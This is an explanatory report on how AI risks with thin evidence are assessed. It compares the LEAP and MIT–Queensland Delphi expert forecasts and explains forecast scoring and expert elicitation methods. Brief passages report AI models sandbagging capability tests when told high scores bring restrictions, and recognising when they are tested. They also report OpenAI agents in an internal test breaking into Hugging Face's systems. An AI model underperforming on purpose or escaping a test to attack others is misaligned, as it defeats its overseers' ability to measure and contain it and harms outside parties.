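# Generating evidence on AI risks where expert forecasts disagree

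## What makes an AI risk poorly understood?

AI risk assessment involves working out which harms artificial intelligence may cause, how likely each one is and how bad it would be. The field is young, and its practitioners know much more about some risks than others. Some harms have identifiable victims and are documented in incident records and surveys. For others, the evidence consists of laboratory results, theoretical arguments and the judgement of specialists, whose probability estimates sometimes differ by a factor of ten or more. Governments have to make decisions about both kinds of risk, so much recent work concerns how to get better evidence where informed people disagree most. The methods include scoring their forecasts, running experiments on the disputed points and obtaining data from the companies that build the systems.

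### Observed harms and partial evidence

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes risks that already cause documented harm from risks that remain uncertain but could be severe. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. The review grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, drew on more than 100 experts and includes work published before December 2025.

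Scams and abusive imagery are the clearest examples of observed harm. Fraudsters have used cloned voices and faked video to trick executives into transferring millions. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. "Observed" means only that a harm certainly happens. Nobody has good figures on how common or severe these harms are, partly because embarrassed victims and institutions do not report them.

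Researchers have only partial evidence on large labour-market effects, AI-enabled hacking, AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. One AI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, but it remains unclear how far a novice would still be held back by the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials and of carrying out the procedures. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while other researchers found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

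AI-assisted hacking is a partly understood risk. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI as strong, and in November 2025 one developer reported an intrusion in which its models had done 80–90% of the work. It is less clear whether AI has made attacks more frequent or more damaging overall, because a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI or from defenders getting better at noticing them.

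Which risks count as poorly understood also changes over time. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, Bengio said that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". At that point the evidence on loss of control still came from laboratory demonstrations, and his team judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it. Then in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The conditions for loss of control are a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In September Bengio, who also co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, said that "all three came together in a real system, not a laboratory", according to Hindustan Times'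 *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*.

### Why the evidence is thin

Some AI risks are poorly understood because there are no past cases to count. Researchers who study AI-enabled pandemics or the permanent loss of control over an AI system have to rely on models, controlled experiments and theory. Labour economists have precedents, but disagree about whether they apply to AI. Earlier waves of automation brought hardship to displaced workers and, in the longer term, strong wage gains for many others. Some economists expect AI to follow that path, while others think a technology able to outdo people at nearly every task would not.

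Researchers cannot gather some evidence without causing the harm they want to study. The most direct test of whether AI helps people build a biological weapon is an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI system. Nobody can ethically run one on a real weapon, and a researcher who tried might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention. Publishing the results could also help an attacker. Researchers therefore set harmless stand-in tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and infer from the results how much AI would help with a real weapon. People disagree about this inference because some think the tasks closely resemble the real work and others think they are far too simple. Governments often classify what they know about other states' use of AI, so outsiders cannot use that information to fill the gap.

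Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Bengio and colleagues note that early uplift studies had small samples and went out of date quickly as capabilities improved. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that their own review needed an interim update to its first edition for the same reason. The UN panel estimated that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, as reported in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. If that rate holds, task complexity will grow by a factor of roughly three to eight during a study that takes a year from first trial to publication.

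Tests have become harder to trust because models now often recognize when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. A reassuring result may therefore understate what a model can do.

Finally, companies hold much of the data. A developer knows what went into a model's training, which safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and it may be running a more capable version than outsiders can access. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private, including trade secrets and security, but secrecy can also hide bad practice. Labour economists can rarely see which workers use AI and for what, so most of their studies rely on a poor substitute, "exposure", which estimates how many of a job's tasks AI could affect. Even with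 the data, few governments could check a developer's claims. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the UN panel cited in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act early, on weak evidence, may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN panel also said in July 2026 that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to the panel's press release as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

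People who accept this description draw opposite lessons from it. The signatories of a statement on the website of RegLab, a Stanford University research group, argue that evidence should meet a high standard before governments make major policy commitments, because a law aimed at a misunderstood risk may do more harm than good. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, stressed in July that waiting is becoming more harmful. Both views can be right about different risks or different measures, and governments can reduce the need to choose between them by acting in stages.

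Some AI researchers and legal scholars argue that when experts disagree about a risk for which there is only some evidence, policymakers should speed up the production of evidence, for instance by encouraging tests before a model's release and protecting the outsiders who probe it. If two people know the same studies and one puts a risk at 2% while the other puts it at 20%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and the existing studies have not shown which. More evidence could be very valuable in such cases. But disagreement is an imperfect guide, because experts can agree and all be mistaken, and some disputes would persist after any study a government could fund. To tell which disputes more evidence could help resolve, policymakers need to know how large a disagreement is and what it is about.

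### Putting numbers on judgement

Two people who both call an AI-enabled biological attack "unlikely" may think they agree when one means a one-in-five chance and the other means one in five hundred. A *probability forecast* replaces the word with a number between 0 and 1 for a stated event and date.

The event needs careful wording so that the forecasting question can reach *resolution*, the point at which it receives a known answer under rules fixed in advance. "Will AI destroy many jobs?" cannot resolve, because people would keep disagreeing about what counts as "many" and what AI had caused. A question that can resolve is "Will the official US unemployment rate for people aged 20 to 24 exceed 15% in any month before 2030?" However, this question captures only part of the worry, and an ordinary recession could make the answer yes.

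A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. It can locate a disagreement that a single number would hide. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two economists both give a 60% chance of mass unemployment if AI comes to do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and a 1% chance if it does not. One thinks such AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the date in question, the other 60%. Their overall forecasts are then

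- 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.069, or about 7%
- 0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.364, or about 36%

The forecasts differ by a factor of five, even though the forecasters do not disagree about labour markets. Nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition is never met.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will occur. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can achieve it without being informative. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

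The usual measure of forecast accuracy, the *Brier score*, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950. Its common form for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, zero is perfect, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25.

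Take two forecasters, Ana and Ben, who give 2% and 20% to a certain kind of cyberattack within a year.

| | Ana (2%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 | (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Attack | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604 | (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64 |

Suppose that Ben was right and the true chance was one in five. Ana still gets the better score whenever no attack happens, which is four times out of five. Correcting this takes many questions. Over 20 similar, independent questions with four attacks, Ana averages 0.192 and Ben 0.160. If the true chance is q, a forecast of p has an average score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for everybody, and the first is smallest when p equals q, so on average a forecaster does best by stating an honest belief. For AI risk, there are no 20 comparable catastrophes to average over. Forecasters are scored on smaller and nearer questions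 instead, and we can only assume that skill on those carries over to the large ones.

The choice of forecasters therefore matters. A *domain expert* has professional knowledge of the risk in question, whatever their forecasting record. Examples are a virologist for pandemics and a security engineer for hacking. AI risks span professions, and a virologist may know little about language models. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency funded from 2011 to 2015. One team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, gave the title to roughly the top 2% of its forecasters each year, mostly for their accuracy on geopolitical and economic questions that resolved within months. Neither group has a long record on the AI questions that matter most to this report.

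### Three things called disagreement

When two forecasts of an AI risk differ, the forecasters may simply be using different definitions. For example, Bengio leads both the 2026 review and the UN panel, but they define loss of control differently. The review's definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly, while the panel's requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The Hugging Face intrusion, which people eventually stopped, doesn't meet the review's definition but comes much closer to the panel's. Two forecasters could agree on every detail of that episode and still give very different probabilities of "loss of control" by 2030. Careful wording removes this kind of dispute without new research.

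Research can help resolve disagreements that come from *different beliefs about testable facts*. For example, experts may disagree about whether a chatbot helps a novice complete laboratory work that the novice could not complete with a search engine. The answer bears on marginal risk, the risk an AI system adds to what existing tools already make possible, and an experiment on harmless procedures can at least narrow the disagreement. Research can also help with disagreements about whether firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff, provided that researchers have access to the adoption data.

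*Different starting assumptions* are harder to change. Some researchers think that AI systems will never have the capabilities that loss of control would require, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time; others find human extinction plausible. Each side interprets new laboratory results in light of its existing beliefs. Even when people interpret a result identically and update correctly, they can still disagree widely. Suppose one person starts at 1% and another at 30%, and both accept that a new finding is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the first should move to about 5% and the second to about 68%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 30 to about 14, but the gap grows from 29 to 63 percentage points.

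## How far apart are the forecasts?

In the summer of 2026, two research teams published very different expert estimates of catastrophic AI risk. In one study, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2030. In the other, the average estimate was above 10% for each of 18 AI risks over roughly the same period. Much of the gap arises because the teams asked different questions and surveyed different groups of experts.

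### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of computer scientists who work on AI, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The researchers looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited authors and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the surveys.

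FRI surveys the panel every month. On many questions, panellists give low, middle and high estimates, and FRI reports the median of the middle ones. Before taking the median, it weights the answers so that respondents match the people it set out to recruit in age, experience, employer and several other respects, and so that the four professions count equally. Weighting cannot correct for traits that FRI does not measure. FRI also pays for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, which gives panellists a reason to report what they believe, but questions about 2100 will resolve too late for payment to have that effect.

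The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, covered catastrophic risk and ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. A catastrophe here means AI directly causing the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The scenario figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the figures without a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

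| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is at most a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median forecast for 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and the forecasts for later dates are five times as high. Panellists who expected little harm and those who expected a lot agreed that this is because faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected earlier, smaller disasters to prompt governments to act.

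These are conditional forecasts, so the difference between the scenarios may include risk that faster progress would not itself cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional forecast does not answer the causal question people usually have in mind, which here is how much risk faster progress would add. Someone picturing rapid progress may also picture an arms race between governments, and some of the extra risk would then come from the race. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a forum post about the panel's scenarios, the slow scenario involves contested predictions, for example about household robots, so it isn't a neutral baseline either.

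FRI also asked about catastrophes from any cause. With rapid progress, the median forecast for 2100 was 15%, compared with 10% for catastrophes caused by AI. FRI calculated AI's share of the total separately for each panellist. The median share was about two-thirds with rapid progress and 30% with slow progress.

The forecasts for a much smaller disaster were far higher. FRI asked for the probability that, before the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from people deliberately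 using AI as a weapon.

The remaining questions concerned crime and politics. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. The median expert also gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid progress, two of today's eight largest democratic economies would turn authoritarian by 2040. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would block the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not resolve the question because Anthropic had already released them.

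### The Delphi study

The higher figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. This one ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 participants, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

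The researchers divided AI risk into 24 categories, including fraud, loss of privacy, power centralization and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. Participants rated only the categories they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each category, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

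Participants made their estimates under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new AI safeguards. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Under business as usual, participants gave 18 of the 24 categories an average probability of catastrophe by 2030 of at least 10%. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, a category that covers skills such as deception and weapons design, whether a person misuses them or the system itself goes wrong. Weapons and cyberattacks followed at 21.0%, power centralization at 18.0%, and competitive races between developers or states at 16.6%.

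When participants assumed mitigations were in place, their estimates fell to about 12% for dangerous capabilities and weapons and to 7% for races. Estimates stayed above 10% for five of the 24 categories and above 5% for all of them. The researchers described the mitigations briefly to avoid steering participants, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined quite different policies.

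### Lining up the questions

The two teams used the word "catastrophe" for very different things.

| | LEAP: catastrophe | LEAP: harm event | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or civilisation-scale intangible harm |
| Causes | All AI causes together | All AI causes together | One category at a time |
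| Period | To 2030, 2050 or 2100 | To 2050 | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
| Summary figure | Median | Median | Mean |
| Scenario | Slow progress, rapid progress or none | None | Business as usual or pragmatic mitigations |
| Result | 0.3% by 2030 (no scenario) | 62% by 2050 (experts) | At least 10% for 18 categories (business as usual) |

The threshold of harm matters most. LEAP's threshold of a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the Delphi study's figure for deaths, and no financial loss counts as a catastrophe in LEAP. The Delphi study's financial threshold of $100 billion is much easier to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it because some AI risks already do more damage than that each year. If participants added up losses over the whole period, losses of a little over $20 billion a year would qualify as a catastrophe, even without any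 single disaster.

The contradiction looks worse when the forecasts are compared for the same date. The 10% that LEAP's experts gave for rapid progress is similar to the Delphi figures, but it covers the period to 2100. For 2030, LEAP's experts gave 0.3%, while the Delphi figures go up to 21.5%, about 70 times as high.

The choice between mean and median also matters, because a few very worried people can pull the mean far above the typical answer. If nine people say 1% and one says 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%. Saeri and colleagues reported means for their Delphi panel and FRI reported medians, so the Delphi figures would probably be higher even if both panels held identical views.

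The scenarios also differ. LEAP's scenarios describe how fast AI improves, and its panellists could assume that governments would respond to warnings. Delphi participants had to assume in the business-as-usual scenario that nobody would add safeguards. The figure for dangerous capabilities fell by nearly half when the question assumed mitigations instead.

Finally, the teams recruited different kinds of people. FRI's panel includes economists and computer scientists who may never have worked on AI risk. Saeri and colleagues wanted specialists in AI risk, let people nominate themselves and asked them only about their own areas. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, participants included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk managers at large companies. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such volunteers may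 be more worried than experts in general. They also acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, as they did in a 2022 tournament on existential risk.

### What is left of the gap

LEAP's harm event is the closest match to the Delphi study's catastrophe, since both count $100 billion in damage. Multiplying the median expert's 62% by the one-in-four chance that the event comes by 2031 gives

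0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 16%.

Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of their 24 catastrophes would happen, but that probability must be at least as high as that of the most likely one, which is 21.5% under business as usual and about 12% with mitigations. LEAP's 16% falls between these two lower bounds, so on this comparison the gap between the forecasts shrinks from a factor of about 70 to less than two.

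The true remainder could be larger, because 21.5% is only a minimum. If the 24 catastrophes were independent, with 18 of them at exactly 10% and six at 5%, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 0.89, or 89%.

That figure can't be taken literally, because the categories overlap and Saeri and colleagues expect the catastrophes to be correlated. But it puts the remaining gap between almost nothing and a factor of about six. The press has tended to ignore this problem. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, for instance, reported the category-by-category results as a single 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm.

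LEAP's event also requires only 50 deaths, which should make its probability higher than the Delphi study's. But it excludes the collapse of democracy and may exclude losses that build up gradually, which should make its probability lower. Multiplying two medians is also only an approximation, because the panellist with the median view on whether the event will happen may not have the median view on when.

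The comparison doesn't cover the largest catastrophes, because Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study had no level of harm above "catastrophic". LEAP's median experts gave 62% to a harm event by 2050 and 2% to the death of a tenth of humanity, which suggests that they expect roughly one such event in thirty to be followed by something that large. Participants in the Delphi study may think the same, or they may think escalation much more likely.

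### Disagreement within the groups

A median can also hide wide disagreement among experts. FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives medians for the catastrophe question but not the spread around them. Results from the panel's first three waves suggest that the spread is wide. When FRI asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the famous unsolved Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a probability above 81% and another quarter gave one below 30%. Across all the questions on which panellists could express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attributed 51% of the variation to disagreement between experts and 49% to each expert's own uncertainty about the answer.

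The Delphi study's mean estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That interval reflects uncertainty about the group's mean, and individual answers ranged more widely. Participants still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe after three rounds of seeing one another's reasons. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement on risks without a historical record, such as misalignment, than on risks with one, such as cybercrime. When participants each listed the three risks that worried them most, no risk appeared on more than 27% of the lists.

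The clearest figures on spread come from a much larger survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled machine-learning researchers since 2016. Its latest round dates from December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 responses. The survey asked how likely future AI progress was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean answer was 18.3%. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

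A quarter of these researchers answered 25% or more, and nearly half answered below 10%. The median of 10% is twice the 5% that LEAP's experts gave for 2100, but this is weak evidence of a real difference, because the AI Impacts question also counts a future in which people survive but are disempowered, and its general version sets no deadline. Only one in ten of the people invited responded, and the survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at those venues.

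Wording also affected these answers. When AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The two milestones sound nearly the same, and the researchers could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Different wording might well change estimates of the probability of catastrophe by a similar proportion.

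Smaller polls show even wider extremes. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought too little was known to give any number. Medians leave out people in that third group. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

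### After the incidents of July 2026

All three expert surveys predate the Hugging Face intrusion, in which AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company. If forecasters took their own models of the risk seriously, the intrusion should have changed some of their forecasts, but it is hard to say whether it did. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) does not appear to have published a repeat of LEAP's Wave 9 risk questions since the intrusion. Wave 10, described in FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of AI and closed on July 7, days before the intrusion.

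FRI's later forecasts come from AI models. On September 10 it asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined almost as in Wave 9. Their median was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, compared with the experts' 0.3%, 2% and 5%. FRI published no figures from the same models before July, so the difference may come from who made the forecasts rather than from the news. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. FRI now repeats the exercise every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), so it should be able to measure how the models' forecasts change after the next incident.

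Some people have become more alarmed in public. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). But people who have grown more worried have more reason to speak up than people who haven't, so such statements are a poor guide to how experts in general have moved. To find out, FRI would have to ask the same panel the Wave 9 questions again, as it did in the spring with its questions about AI timelines (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

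## How is expert judgement turned into probabilities?

Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for asking experts to estimate probabilities or quantities and explain their reasoning. Nuclear regulators, volcanologists and public health agencies use it when they have too little data for ordinary statistics. The people running an elicitation must decide how to question the experts, how much weight to give each one and how to combine their answers. Experts' answers about AI risks are so far apart that these decisions can make the final probability several times higher or lower.

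### Questioning the experts

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Saeri and colleagues used it for their study of 24 AI risks. Experts read a briefing and privately write down estimates and reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of their agreements, their disagreements and the reasons given for outlying answers, and the experts revise their estimates. The cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*).

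Anonymity lets experts disagree with a famous colleague, or change their minds, without embarrassment. But people may still move towards the group's answer without having learned anything, which makes the final answers look more certain than they should. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, describes Delphi as a way of forcing agreement, but that description doesn't fit studies with a fixed number of rounds, such as Saeri and colleagues', whose participants still disagreed sharply at the end. Three rounds of Delphi typically take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour.

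The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi method named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts investigate the question and give private estimates. They then discuss these as a group, mainly to find out whether everyone has read the question the same way and whether anyone has evidence that the others lack. Each expert then privately gives a second estimate, which doesn't have to agree with the others, and the analyst aggregates only these.

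IDEA also breaks each question about a quantity into four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies between your low and your high?

In the IDEA protocol, experts give a range first and then say how confident they are in it. This is meant to reduce overconfidence. People who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it when they think about extremes, and people asked for a "90% range" usually give one that is much too narrow.

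Since experts choose their own level of confidence, analysts have to convert the ranges to a common level before comparing them. A simple method is to stretch each side of the range in proportion to the change in confidence. Suppose an expert estimates that 40 criminal groups will attempt a certain attack next year, and is 60% confident that the number will be between 20 and 80. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies both distances from the best estimate by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives 10 to 100.

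A procedure for turning expert judgement into probabilities only helps if events the expert gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), nine cybersecurity experts went through such a procedure and differed greatly in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty.

### Weighting experts by their performance

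The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the *classical model* to test whether an expert's ranges can be trusted. Experts answer the questions the analyst cares about, along with seed questions whose answers the analyst knows and the experts do not. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the formulas.

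For each seed question, the expert states three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one that it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should catch the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If pₖ stands for these expected shares, sₖ for the shares that actually occurred and N for the number of seed questions, the mismatch is

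T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The *calibration score*, C, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would by chance do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Analysts look it up in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The example below uses two invented experts who each answer 20 seed questions.

| | Truth below the range | Lower half | Upper half | Truth above the range | Calibration score |
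|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

An expert could do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an *information score*, I, which rewards narrow ones. It is the average over the seed questions of

Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the fraction of the whole plausible range that bin k covers. The plausible range stretches from the lowest value that any expert gave to the highest, including the true answer, plus 10% at each end. Someone who spreads the bins over this range in proportion to their probabilities scores zero.

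An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score falls below a cut-off. The analyst rescales the weights to add up to one, and chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

In practice, calibration affects the weights much more than information does. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, a review of a World Health Organization study, describes a twofold difference in information as already very noticeable. A and B differ in calibration by a factor of about 100, so even if B were twice as informative, A would get 98% of the weight.

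Weights in real studies can be almost as lopsided. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine clinicians answered 14 seed questions and then estimated the chance that various elderly patients would die within 30 days. Two surgical residents together received 93% of the performance weight. Across the patients, the pooled estimates ranged from 20.7% to 62.7% with equal weights and from 11.9% to 50.8% with performance weights.

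Early comparisons by Cooke and his colleague Louis Goossens suggested that performance weighting produces better forecasts, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two flaws in those comparisons. Cooke and Goossens tested the methods on the same seed questions they had used to set the weights, and they measured success by calibration times information, the same quantity that gives an expert more weight.

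Eggstaff and colleagues avoided testing weights on the same questions used to set them. For each of 62 past elicitations, they split the seed questions in every possible way, set the weights on one part and tested them on the other. Performance weights generally scored higher than equal weights, according to *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, a defence of the method by researchers who had used it to forecast sea-level rise. This is the best evidence for performance weighting, but it still relies on Cooke's own measure of success.

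Unlike the Brier score, that measure does not always reward honest answers. An expert could improve a calibration score by giving very wide ranges on 18 questions and absurd ranges on the other two, so that the expected number of correct answers fell outside the ranges.

### Seed questions for AI risk

Good seed questions closely resemble the real ones. For *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*, the facilitator tested experts on past changes in food prices and then asked them about future changes. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the ideal seed is a quantity that nobody knows yet but somebody will soon measure.

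Analysts have no set of past AI-enabled epidemics to use for seed questions. They could ask about next year's ransomware losses or how well students will do in a laboratory trial, but an expert who is good at those questions may be no good at judging how often a rare attack would kill a million people. Analysts also need a fair number of seed questions, each of which takes up the experts' time. The decision analyst Robert Clemen thinks the classical method probably needs more than ten to work well, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020).

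Even a long list of AI seed questions might contain little information, because the answers would tend to move together. If AI improved faster than everyone expected in a given year, benchmark scores, company revenues and AI-assisted attacks might all be higher than forecast, and a good forecaster would look overconfident because of one surprise. The standard calibration score counts each miss as separate evidence. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the seed questions depended on one another. Calleo also re-examined three studies on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, and estimated that their 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, they carry no more information than about 15 independent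 questions, however many there are.

For these reasons, performance weighting is hard to justify for AI catastrophes at present, although it may suit nearer questions about cybercrime or employment.

### Combining the answers

Without performance weights, the analyst still has to choose how to pool the answers. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 30%.

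| Pooling rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Median | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 7.3% |

To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts each probability p to odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Every row of the table uses the same expert answers, but someone who reads "7.3%" will probably worry much more than someone who reads "1%".

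The arithmetic mean is defensible if one of the five experts probably understands the risk correctly and nobody can tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average of their answers. The highest answer, 30%, contributes 6 of the mean's 7.3 percentage points. Giving one answer this much weight may be appropriate when the harm would be enormous, because a one-in-five chance that this expert is right is a good reason for precautions. But it also lets one badly mistaken or careless expert strongly influence the result.

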